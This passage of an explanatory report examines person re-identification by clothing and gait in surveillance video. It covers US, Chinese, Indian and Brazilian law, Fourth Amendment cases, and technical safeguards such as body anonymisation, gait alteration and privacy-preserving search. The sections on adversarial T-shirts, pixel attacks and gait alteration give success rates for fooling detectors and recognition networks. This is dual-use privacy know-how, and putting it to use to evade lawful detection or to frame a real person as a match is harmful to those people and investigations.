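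The wider definitions have only minor effects elsewhere in the section. For example, police may use software that blurs video before its release, but not if the software can also recognise people by face or gait.

The narrow rule resulted from a political compromise. The legislature advanced stronger restrictions in 2020, but the governor rejected them and signed what the ACLU of Massachusetts calls "much weaker language". House Bill 4640, from the 2025–26 session, would carry out a state commission's recommendations and regulate police use of biometric surveillance technologies, according to Legiplex's summary. A separate proposal for companies, the Massachusetts General Court's *Bill S.43*, names "pattern of gait or movement" and covers data that merely "assist in identifying" someone. That wording would fit re-ID well, because a match between two cameras often helps to identify a person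 without supplying a name.

### City bans

Most city bans cover only faces. Boston's 2020 ordinance bans "face surveillance" by the city and defines the term by the physical characteristics of a person's face. Unlike most cities, Portland, Oregon, also restricts shops and other private businesses, but only in their use of face recognition. Neither ban covers software that matches people by their bodies without using the face.

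Oakland, California, banned face recognition in 2019 and widened the ban in 2021 to other remote biometric recognition. The ban now covers bodily and behavioural characteristics observed from a distance, including gait and build. San Francisco bans most city use of face recognition but treats gait recognition software as surveillance technology, which needs an approved policy. A 2024 ballot measure lets the city's police use new technology for up to a year before seeking that approval.

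Congress has considered a ban like Oakland's. The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act would have stopped federal agencies from using systems that recognise people by face, voice, gait or other lasting characteristics. Its sponsors introduced it in 2020, 2021 and 2023, but it did not pass.

### The search for the green jacket

The Illinois, California and Washington laws don't apply to police, and Illinois also exempts police contractors. Police in those states could search for a person by jacket and then by gait without breaking these laws. In Texas, the law for companies does not apply to criminal investigations, and the newer section on government use excludes data from video.

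Massachusetts law defines facial recognition separately from remote biometric recognition, which covers gait. An officer's search for "green jacket" falls outside both definitions because a jacket is not a characteristic of the body. A search for "man with a limp" may count as remote biometric recognition, since the exemption for "the use of search terms to sort images" appears only in the definition of facial recognition. The distinction makes no practical difference at present, because the rule on court orders applies to neither search, but it could matter a great deal if a new law attached restrictions to the same definitions.

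Boston's ban would not prevent a search by gait, but Oakland's would. In Oakland, even a search by jacket would risk breaking the ban if the software compared whole bodies, because a network trained to do that usually uses build as well as clothing. Police there would run less risk with software that searches colour labels without comparing bodies.

### Public observation and the Fourth Amendment

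The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches by the government. If a police method counts as a "search", officers usually need a warrant based on probable cause, with exceptions for emergencies. The amendment does not restrict a shop that tracks its own customers.

Watching someone in public is not ordinarily a search. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed police to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin with a radio beeper, because anyone on the road could have seen where it went. Officers can likewise stand on a corner and look for a man in a green jacket.

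*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited this rule. Police had obtained a week of location records from a suspect's phone company without a warrant, and the Court held that this was a search. According to Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026), the Court said that people keep some of the amendment's protection in public. The records were detailed, covered everyone with a phone, and let police look up past movements at almost no cost. But the Court said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

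The closest precedent for re-ID concerns aerial surveillance of Baltimore. In a 2020 police trial, planes photographed most of the city once a second during daylight, and the pictures were kept for 45 days. Each person appeared as a dot, with no visible face, clothing or build. Police could follow a dot from a crime scene to a building, then use street cameras and license plate readers to identify the person.

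In June 2021 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled 8–7 that police needed a warrant to use data from Baltimore's surveillance planes. The majority reasoned that people's movements are enough to identify them. For instance, a person who appears as a dot leaving the same house each morning probably lives there. The dissenting judges objected that the planes couldn't identify anyone by themselves or follow a person overnight. The ruling binds federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

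Re-identification joins sightings into a route in much the same way as surveillance from planes, but it uses more detail than aerial images that show people as dots. It can also reconnect a person's track after a night indoors, which the planes could not do.

### The phone location ruling of June 2026

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that even brief access to phone location records is a search. Police investigating a robbery had obtained Google's records of phones within 150 metres of a credit union, and about two hours of movements for some of them. The Court rejected the government's argument that two hours was too short to reveal much.

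Part of the reasoning would help the man in the green jacket. The Court rejected any "grace period" of a few hours, especially when officers can pick the hours from an all-encompassing database. A city's stored video is such a database, at least for the streets its cameras cover. The Court also repeated that a search does not become lawful because of what it finds, so it should not matter if the software located the man only three times.

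Another part of the *Carpenter* opinion would help the police defend camera tracking. The Court distinguished *Knotts* partly because the car in that case stayed on public roads, whereas people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices. City cameras film mostly streets and stations, so they may show a person entering a clinic but not which floor the person went to.

Five justices relied on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result, but on the ground that the location records were Chatrie's own property, much like a diary. That reasoning would be hard to apply to video that belongs to the city, so a challenge to re-ID might need the support of all five justices who relied on privacy.

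Justice Alito complained in dissent that the decision seemed to cover any method that lets police easily obtain location information with technology that did not exist in an earlier age. On that reading, police would also need a warrant to use re-ID. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls such alarm overblown and the decision a modest expansion of *Carpenter*.

### Disagreement over plate readers

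No American court seems to have ruled on searching city video for people by their clothing or gait. The closest current cases concern automatic number-plate readers, which also record people's movements on public streets and store the data for later searches.

| Records | Sightings of one person or car per day | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone company records (*Carpenter*) | 101 | Yes |
| Google location records (*Chatrie*) | About 720 | Yes |
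| Plate readers, Norfolk, Virginia | 3.5 and 2.4 | No |
| Plate readers, Oklahoma case | About 1.7 | Yes |

Two residents sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, which photographed their cars 475 and 325 times in four and a half months (WHRO, 2026). In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the cameras in *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026). According to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the court did so because the cameras did not capture the whole of people's movements.

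In October 2026, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma reached the opposite conclusion about a deputy who had looked up a car without a warrant, apparently because it had a California plate. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the deputy received a month of data with more than 50 sightings in several states. Hill called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance". In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama was not persuaded by this reasoning and ruled that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads.

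The number of sightings evidently does not decide these cases, since the Oklahoma driver was recorded less often than the Norfolk residents. The judges disagree about whether to consider the whole system or only the gaps in what it recorded about one person. Tokson (2026) reads the recent federal and state cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, but wrote this two weeks before the Alabama ruling was reported.

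Two appeals could give clearer guidance. In April, Soyfer and Frommer (2026) filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* for the Norfolk residents in the court that decided the Baltimore case. *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026) describes how the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union have asked the Sixth Circuit to require a warrant in *United States v. Sturdivant*.

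### Whether re-ID should need a warrant

The main argument for requiring a warrant is the scale of the tracking. Suppose the man passes 20 cameras a day and the software finds half of those appearances. A week's search would return 70 sightings, or ten a day, several times as many as the plate readers in Norfolk or Oklahoma recorded. They would show him on foot, which doors he was outside and who was with him. Before this software existed, police would have had to assign officers to watch hundreds of hours of video to assemble such a record, and they would rarely have done so. Hiding his gait would also be harder for him than leaving a phone or car at home.

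Supporters of warrantless searches can reply that every picture shows something any passer-by could have seen. Police have watched security footage for decades without a warrant, and *Carpenter* did not restrict that practice. Software that finds a green jacket does the same job faster. They can also argue that re-ID leaves gaps and makes mistakes, so it gives a much poorer record of someone's life than a phone does.

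The argument about errors is the weakest of these. A person wrongly matched to the suspect still has their movements examined, and may have more reason to complain than the suspect. Errors also make it harder to act on the result. In the earlier live watchlist example, only about one alarm in 164 was correct, which would be a very poor basis for probable cause.

The argument about ordinary video review is much stronger, and *Chatrie* makes it harder to rebut. The Court refused to make protection for phone records depend on how much police looked at. If the same approach applied to cameras, judges would have to treat a ten-minute search of one station and a week-long search of a whole city alike, or find some other distinction, perhaps between one site's cameras and a connected network. A rule based on the network seems more workable, because connecting cameras creates the power to follow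 people everywhere. It would also treat searches by clothing and by gait the same way, unlike most of the statutes.

Even a warrant might not make a gait search lawful. To find one man by his gait, the software has to compare him with everyone the cameras recorded that week. In *Chatrie*, Google similarly had to search many users' records to find a few phones, and the Court left open whether a warrant for such a search can be valid. Even if a court later found the search unlawful, it might still allow the evidence, because judges often admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a defective warrant. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) expects this to happen in Chatrie's case.

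### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers information about any identified or identifiable person. It classes biometric data and a person's whereabouts as sensitive. A company that tracked a customer by a green jacket could therefore hold sensitive data once it had built up a record of the customer's movements, even though a jacket is not biometric, and would usually need the customer's separate consent. The law allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them, and requires clear signs. Using the images for any other purpose requires separate consent.

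China's rules on face recognition, which took effect in June 2025, are more detailed than its general law on personal information but much narrower. Organisations may not make face recognition the only way to verify someone if another method would serve the same purpose. They must keep face data on the device in most cases, and must register with the authorities once they store the faces of 100,000 people. The rules don't cover gait or build, so a property manager who replaced a face scanner with a gait scanner would no longer have to follow them, but would still have to follow the general law. China also published a voluntary national standard for the security of gait data in 2022.

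The Chinese state has far more freedom than companies do. The general law applies to public bodies, but they do not need consent to carry out their legal duties and need not notify people if doing so would obstruct those duties. A regulation in force since April 2025 requires operators of public security cameras to keep footage for at least 30 days and lets police retrieve it for their work. Chinese police could probably run both searches for the man in the green jacket without asking a court.

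### India and Brazil

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no special category for biometric data, so a gait embedding gets the same protection as an address. Most of the Act's duties take effect only in 2027. Criminal investigations will be exempt from most of them, including the need for consent, although police must still keep the data secure. The Act would therefore place few limits on a search like the one in Nagpur, whichever cue the software used.

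Brazil's general data protection law treats biometric data as sensitive when it is linked to a person. But it does not apply to data processed solely for public security or criminal investigation, which it leaves to separate legislation. A Brazilian shop that recognised customers by their gait would have to follow the stricter rules for sensitive data, but the general law would not cover a police search for a man in a green jacket.

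## Technical and institutional safeguards

Where the law puts few limits on searching for people by clothing or gait, protection depends largely on how operators build and run their systems. An operator can alter the footage, limit what the search model can find, protect the stored data and control who may search it. People can also try to protect themselves through what they wear. Blurring faces, the most familiar measure, does very little to prevent re-identification.

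### Blurring faces

In *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020) blurred the faces in several re-ID datasets and tested six networks on them. Average mAP fell from 58.1% to 56.7%, and retraining the networks on blurred pictures raised it to 57.4%. The researchers welcomed this result because it meant they could publish blurred datasets that were still useful for re-ID research, but it also means that passers-by can't rely on face blurring to make them anonymous.

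*A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) later tested surveillance footage of people in modest dress and also found only a marginal drop in accuracy. But faces can still matter. The face detector in the first study missed about a tenth of the faces in Market-1501, and most people in the datasets kept the same clothes on. Metz and colleagues found that when people change clothes, covering their faces makes body networks less accurate.

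Blurring faces is still worthwhile because it hinders ordinary face recognition, which makes people harder to name. But it does little to stop a system from following a woman from a shop to a station by her red coat.

### Replacing the whole body

*ReGenHuman* (2026) points out that clothing and tattoos remain visible after a system replaces someone's face. Its method replaces the whole person with a generated one and guarantees that no pixel of the original body reaches the output. The original person may still be identifiable, because the generated one can keep their pose, outline and way of moving.

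*Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods, including the researchers' own system, MOSAIC. MOSAIC removes each person from the video and generates a replacement with a different age group, build, skin tone and outfit. DeepPrivacy2, an older system, replaces people one frame at a time. The researchers used images from 50 original clips to search the anonymised versions, always comparing different moments. Random guessing would succeed about 2% of the time. The table shows rank-1 accuracy for four kinds of recognition network.

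| Treatment | Appearance | Clothes-changing | Face | Gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 96.2% | 98.4% | 83.0% |
| New face only | 97.5% | 95.2% | 22.4% | 76.6% |
| Whole body blurred | 78.7% | 85.1% | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| Whole body greyed out | 6.1% | 8.9% | 4.1% | 21.3% |
| New body, ReGenHuman | 63.8% | 80.8% | 26.3% | 70.2% |
| New body, DeepPrivacy2 | 33.1% | 30.1% | 4.9% | 74.5% |
| New body, MOSAIC | 24.5% | 19.5% | 4.9% | 42.6% |

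Replacing the face gave no protection against body matching, and blurring the whole body gave little. Greying out the body worked best, but it hides what the person is doing. MOSAIC was the most private of the three methods that generate a new body, though it preserved pose less well than DeepPrivacy2 (0.54 against 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match).

Some of MOSAIC's remaining 24.5% may come from the background, since each clip has its own scene and the crops include some of it. But none of the recognition networks had been trained on MOSAIC's output, and one that had might do better.

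Removing identity also conflicts with keeping footage useful. Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *StablePrivacy* that their method preserves some information about clothing type and colour, which re-ID networks can use. The method halved rank-1 accuracy for gait but did not prevent gait matching. When they trained a re-ID network on anonymised footage from the MARS dataset and tested it on real people, its rank-1 accuracy was only about 3 points lower than after training on the original footage. Anonymised footage can therefore protect the people in it and still help someone build a system to search for others.

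*Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reduced the rank-1 accuracy of re-identification software to 16.9%, compared with 33.4% for an earlier anonymisation method, but warns that acquaintances may still recognise someone's pose and build.

Simple masking can run on a small device. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) describes smart glasses that cover bystanders with grey rectangles before any picture leaves the device. A network that compares outlines then did no better than chance (10.9% against 11.1%). But the small test computer took about 21 seconds to process ten seconds of video, and the system found only 87% of people when the test included small figures in the background, leaving the rest unprotected.

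### Altering the walk

A walk is hard to disguise by changing one feature. Hanisch and colleagues removed or distorted different features of motion-capture recordings and retrained the recognition system each time. They found that the identifying information is highly redundant, so a system can often use other features when one is missing.

*GaitProtector* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) alters the whole silhouette sequence, making it less like the walker's own and more like that of another chosen person. In a test with 15 walkers, rank-1 accuracy fell from 89.6% to 15.0%. The alteration also reduced the accuracy of a gait-based scoliosis screening system from 91.4% to 74.2%, about tripling its errors.

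The method could also lead a police search to direct suspicion at someone who was not in the footage. In the test, the recognition networks matched 56.7% of the altered walks to the chosen target, who was a real person. It would be safer to make the altered walks resemble those of an invented person.

The networks in that test had not trained on altered walks, which is an important limitation because an attacker could train on them. *MIRAGE* (2026), a different project from the smart-glasses system of the same name, alters skeleton recordings. An attacker who retrained a network on the altered data still identified 43.4% of people, compared with 75.4% from the raw data. The strongest attacker identified 49.3%, compared with 2.5% by chance, and the paper describes its method as reducing identity leakage rather than as anonymisation. An alternative method cut identification to 12.2%, but a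 network trained on its output recognised only 55.4% of actions, compared with 89.1% on raw data.

The smart-glasses team found a similar problem when they altered the pose data sent to a cloud server. A simple matching method that had not trained on the altered data identified only 3.8% of 50 people, but a stronger network trained on that data identified 26.2%. A supplier who reports only the first kind of test may greatly overstate the protection.

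### Object-search models that recognise people

Police could use a general search model to find a particular bag or car in hours of video. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether leaving people out of such a model's training data would prevent it from tracking people. They used two training sets of about 93,000 images each from the online video collection YouTube-VIS. One included 1,792 people and the other included none.

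They trained four kinds of network on each set and then searched for people. The table gives mAP for EVA-02, the most accurate.

| Test | Trained with people | Trained without people |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VIS | 89.7% | 87.2% |
| CUHK03 | 38.3% | 34.6% |
| Market-1501 | 30.7% | 25.8% |

Removing people from the training data made surprisingly little difference. However, the 87.2% score on YouTube-VIS is a poor guide to performance in surveillance, because its tests mostly match frames from the same video. On CUHK03 and Market-1501, which contain low-resolution pictures from separate cameras, the networks trained without people scored between about 18% and 35%.

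These networks had also had earlier, more general training, which may have included images of people. To test whether that mattered, the researchers trained one network, CLIP, from scratch without any images of people. It still scored 78.4% on YouTube-VIS and 17.7% on Market-1501, so the ability doesn't require pictures of people at any stage of training.

The study also casts doubt on an earlier comparison. CLIP with only its general training scored 14.7% on Market-1501, compared with the 0.4% that Balasubramanian reported. Nguyen and colleagues first removed the background from the images, which may explain some of the difference.

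The researchers then tested two safeguards. One, index exclusion, uses a detector to find people and leaves their embeddings out of the searchable store. It fails when the detector misclassifies a person as something else.

Confusion loss changes the network itself. Ordinary training gives similar embeddings to pictures of the same thing, whereas this extra loss pushes apart embeddings of people that are too similar:

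(1/γ) × log(1 + Σ e^(γ(s − m)))

Here s is the similarity of two training pictures of people, and the sum covers every pair whose similarity exceeds a margin m. The setting γ controls how strongly the most similar pairs dominate the loss. With m at 0.2 and γ at 10, a single pair with a similarity of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.60, and a single pair with a similarity of 0.3 gives 0.13. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that would be easiest to match.

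The next table shows CLIP's mAP with each safeguard. OVIS is a video dataset in which objects are often partly hidden behind other things.

| Safeguard | YouTube-VIS, people | YouTube-VIS, other objects | OVIS, people | OVIS, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 89.9% | 66.9% | 63.5% |
| Index exclusion | 4.4% | 89.0% | 0.8% | 63.0% |
| Confusion loss | 10.6% | 82.8% | 7.7% | 51.9% |
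| Both | 1.7% | 82.0% | 0.1% | 51.5% |

On YouTube-VIS, the safeguards together cut mean average precision (mAP) for people to below 2% and left it at 82.0% for other objects, about nine-tenths of the original score. Index exclusion alone provided most of the protection and lowered mAP for other objects by less than a point. Confusion loss is more useful where the detector performs poorly. On Market-1501, mAP was 3.7% with index exclusion and 0.4% with confusion loss.

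Confusion loss is less effective when an image shows only part of a person. On the CUHK03 dataset, it reduced mean average precision to 0.6% for full images, but searches using partial images scored up to 6.1%. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a detector used to exclude people from the index may miss some groups more often than others, leaving them searchable. An operator can remove either safeguard by no longer excluding people from the index or by installing an unmodified model.

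### Protecting stored data

Encryption protects embeddings from a thief who copies the database, but not from an employee who is allowed to search it. Protection is stronger if someone other than the operator holds the keys. In Umair and colleagues' design, the glasses encrypt the original pictures of each bystander, and a trusted third party releases keys for that person and a limited period only if the bystander consents. A city could adapt this so that a court released the keys for one station and one afternoon. Umair and colleagues tested encryption and local recovery in a prototype, but not the full consent procedure. The protection also fails if the third party colludes with the operator.

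Another approach adds random noise to the embeddings. *CityGuard* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) does this using differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. The limit is set by a parameter, ε. At ε = 2, the probability can change by at most a factor of about 7.4, apart from a small chance δ that the guarantee fails. The paper reports 90.8% rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 at this setting, compared with 97.5% without noise.

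That result doesn't fit the paper's own formula. For embeddings with a length of at most 1, the standard deviation of the noise in each number must be at least

2 × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

which is about 4.8 when δ is 0.00001. Comparing a query of length 1 with a stored embedding would normally give a similarity between −1 and 1. The noise would typically shift that by 4.8, leaving the ranking close to random. The experiment probably used much less noise than the formula requires, in which case the privacy guarantee does not hold.

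*CityGuard* also has a fairness table that compares groups by language, which pictures of pedestrians do not show. The table's attributes and main columns match those in *FairEnc* (2026), a paper on detecting glaucoma, so it is not usable evidence about fairness in re-ID.

Even a sound version of this method would face a conflict between accuracy and privacy. If the noisy embeddings still find the right person nine times out of ten, the operator can still follow that person.

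Deleting data early is simpler and more dependable, provided the operator deletes the video as well as the embeddings. An operator that keeps one day of footage instead of 30 holds records of about a thirtieth as many people, so a search at the same threshold produces about a thirtieth as many false matches. The system also cannot match a person in a red coat to the same person in a dark suit a month later. Early deletion hampers investigations of crimes that victims report late. It would hamper searches for missing people less, because clothing is most useful in the first hours.

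Operators can also keep camera data separate from payment records, number plates and staff lists. This makes casual identification harder, but a single approved link between these datasets can still connect a name to a person's whole route.

### Clothing designed to confuse detectors

Some printed patterns can prevent a detector from drawing a box around the wearer, so the re-ID network never receives a cropped image of that person. In *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested a printed T-shirt on people moving in front of real cameras. The shirt defeated the detector YOLOv2 in 57% of cases, compared with 74% in digital simulations.

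A success rate of 57% per frame offers weak protection, because a camera records many frames a second and one good crop may be enough for a search. The test also used only one older detector, so it is little evidence of how the method would perform against the systems police use in 2026.

Digital attacks look far more powerful. Fu and colleagues report that altering pixels reduced the rank-1 accuracy of the re-ID network TransReID from 95.2% to 3.7%. This attack requires full knowledge of the network and control over the picture after the camera has taken it, and a pedestrian normally has neither.

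There is better evidence for changing clothes than for wearing a shirt patterned to confuse detectors, because a change of clothes makes many re-identification networks far less accurate. Neither method is a fair substitute for limits on the system's operator. A patterned shirt may also attract the attention of human guards, and it might hide its wearer from a car's pedestrian detector.

### Rules for searches

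To get a warrant, an officer must justify the search to someone outside the investigation, and the warrant can specify the person, the cameras and the hours. The EU's approval rules for biometric searches are similar, but a search based only on clothing may fall outside them. A judge also needs to know how often the system's matches are likely to be wrong.

A policy can limit the purpose of searches to investigating serious crimes and finding missing people. The known evidence on compliance is discouraging. Officers in San Francisco and Austin asked other agencies to run face searches that their own rules restricted, and French police reportedly used BriefCam for eight years without telling the regulator. But journalists look for breaches, so these cases don't show how often police follow the rules.

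The EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires police systems to log when and why someone consults personal data. These logs are useful for oversight. Corvin could find 1,200 Flock searches for loitering only because officers had entered their reasons. But a log helps prevent misuse only if somebody reads it. A re-ID log should also keep the candidates that the reviewer rejected, so that a defence lawyer can tell how many other people looked similar. Since the log would then contain pictures of innocent people, it needs its own access controls and deletion date.

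**Local accuracy tests.** Re-ID networks can be much less accurate on unfamiliar footage, so a buyer should test a product on the cameras it will be used with. Volunteers could walk past the cameras on different days and in different clothes, with some volunteers left out of the gallery. The test has to be fairly large, because with 50 volunteers, a measured miss rate of 69% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Measuring a false alarm rate of 1% to within 0.3 points would take about 4,200 independent searches for people who are not in the gallery.

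One safeguard is to treat a match only as a lead. The 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's wrongful arrest case bars Detroit police from arresting anyone solely because of a face recognition match and requires an audit of earlier cases. Such rules are necessary but easy to break. A January 2025 *Washington Post* investigation found police departments arresting people on face matches without independent evidence, often against their own policies. For body matching, the rule should also require a different kind of evidence, such as a phone record.

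A buyer has the most influence before signing the contract. It can require the supplier to disable face recognition, keep logs that users can't switch off, allow outside audits and accept cancellation if the product fails a local test. It should also ask for a working demonstration, since VIDIZMO advertised a search that it had not yet built. San Francisco requires an approved policy for surveillance technology, but there seems to be no study of whether such public checks reduce misuse.

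### Whether safeguards legitimise surveillance

Opponents argue that safeguards make re-ID acceptable without making it safe. Once a city has connected its cameras and written a policy, officials can present each new use as a small extension and later relax the policy. San Francisco's 2024 ballot measure, which loosened the city's approval rule for police, supports this concern. The overlearning study adds a technical reason for concern, because a city that buys only an object-search tool may also get the ability to follow people.

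Supporters reply that a complete ban would also prevent the use of re-identification to find a lost child or a care home resident who has wandered off. In those cases a false match usually does little harm. A ban would also slow the review of video after a violent attack. Re-identification very likely has some benefit in these situations, though its size is uncertain.

The case for a ban seems strongest for live searches of everyone who passes and for archives that cover months. Most of the errors and stored routes in those systems involve people whom nobody suspects, and the available safeguards barely change this. The case is much weaker for one approved search of a few hours of recordings. A law could ban the first two uses and permit the third, but all three can run on the same cameras and software, so the law would work only if somebody outside the police regularly checked the logs.
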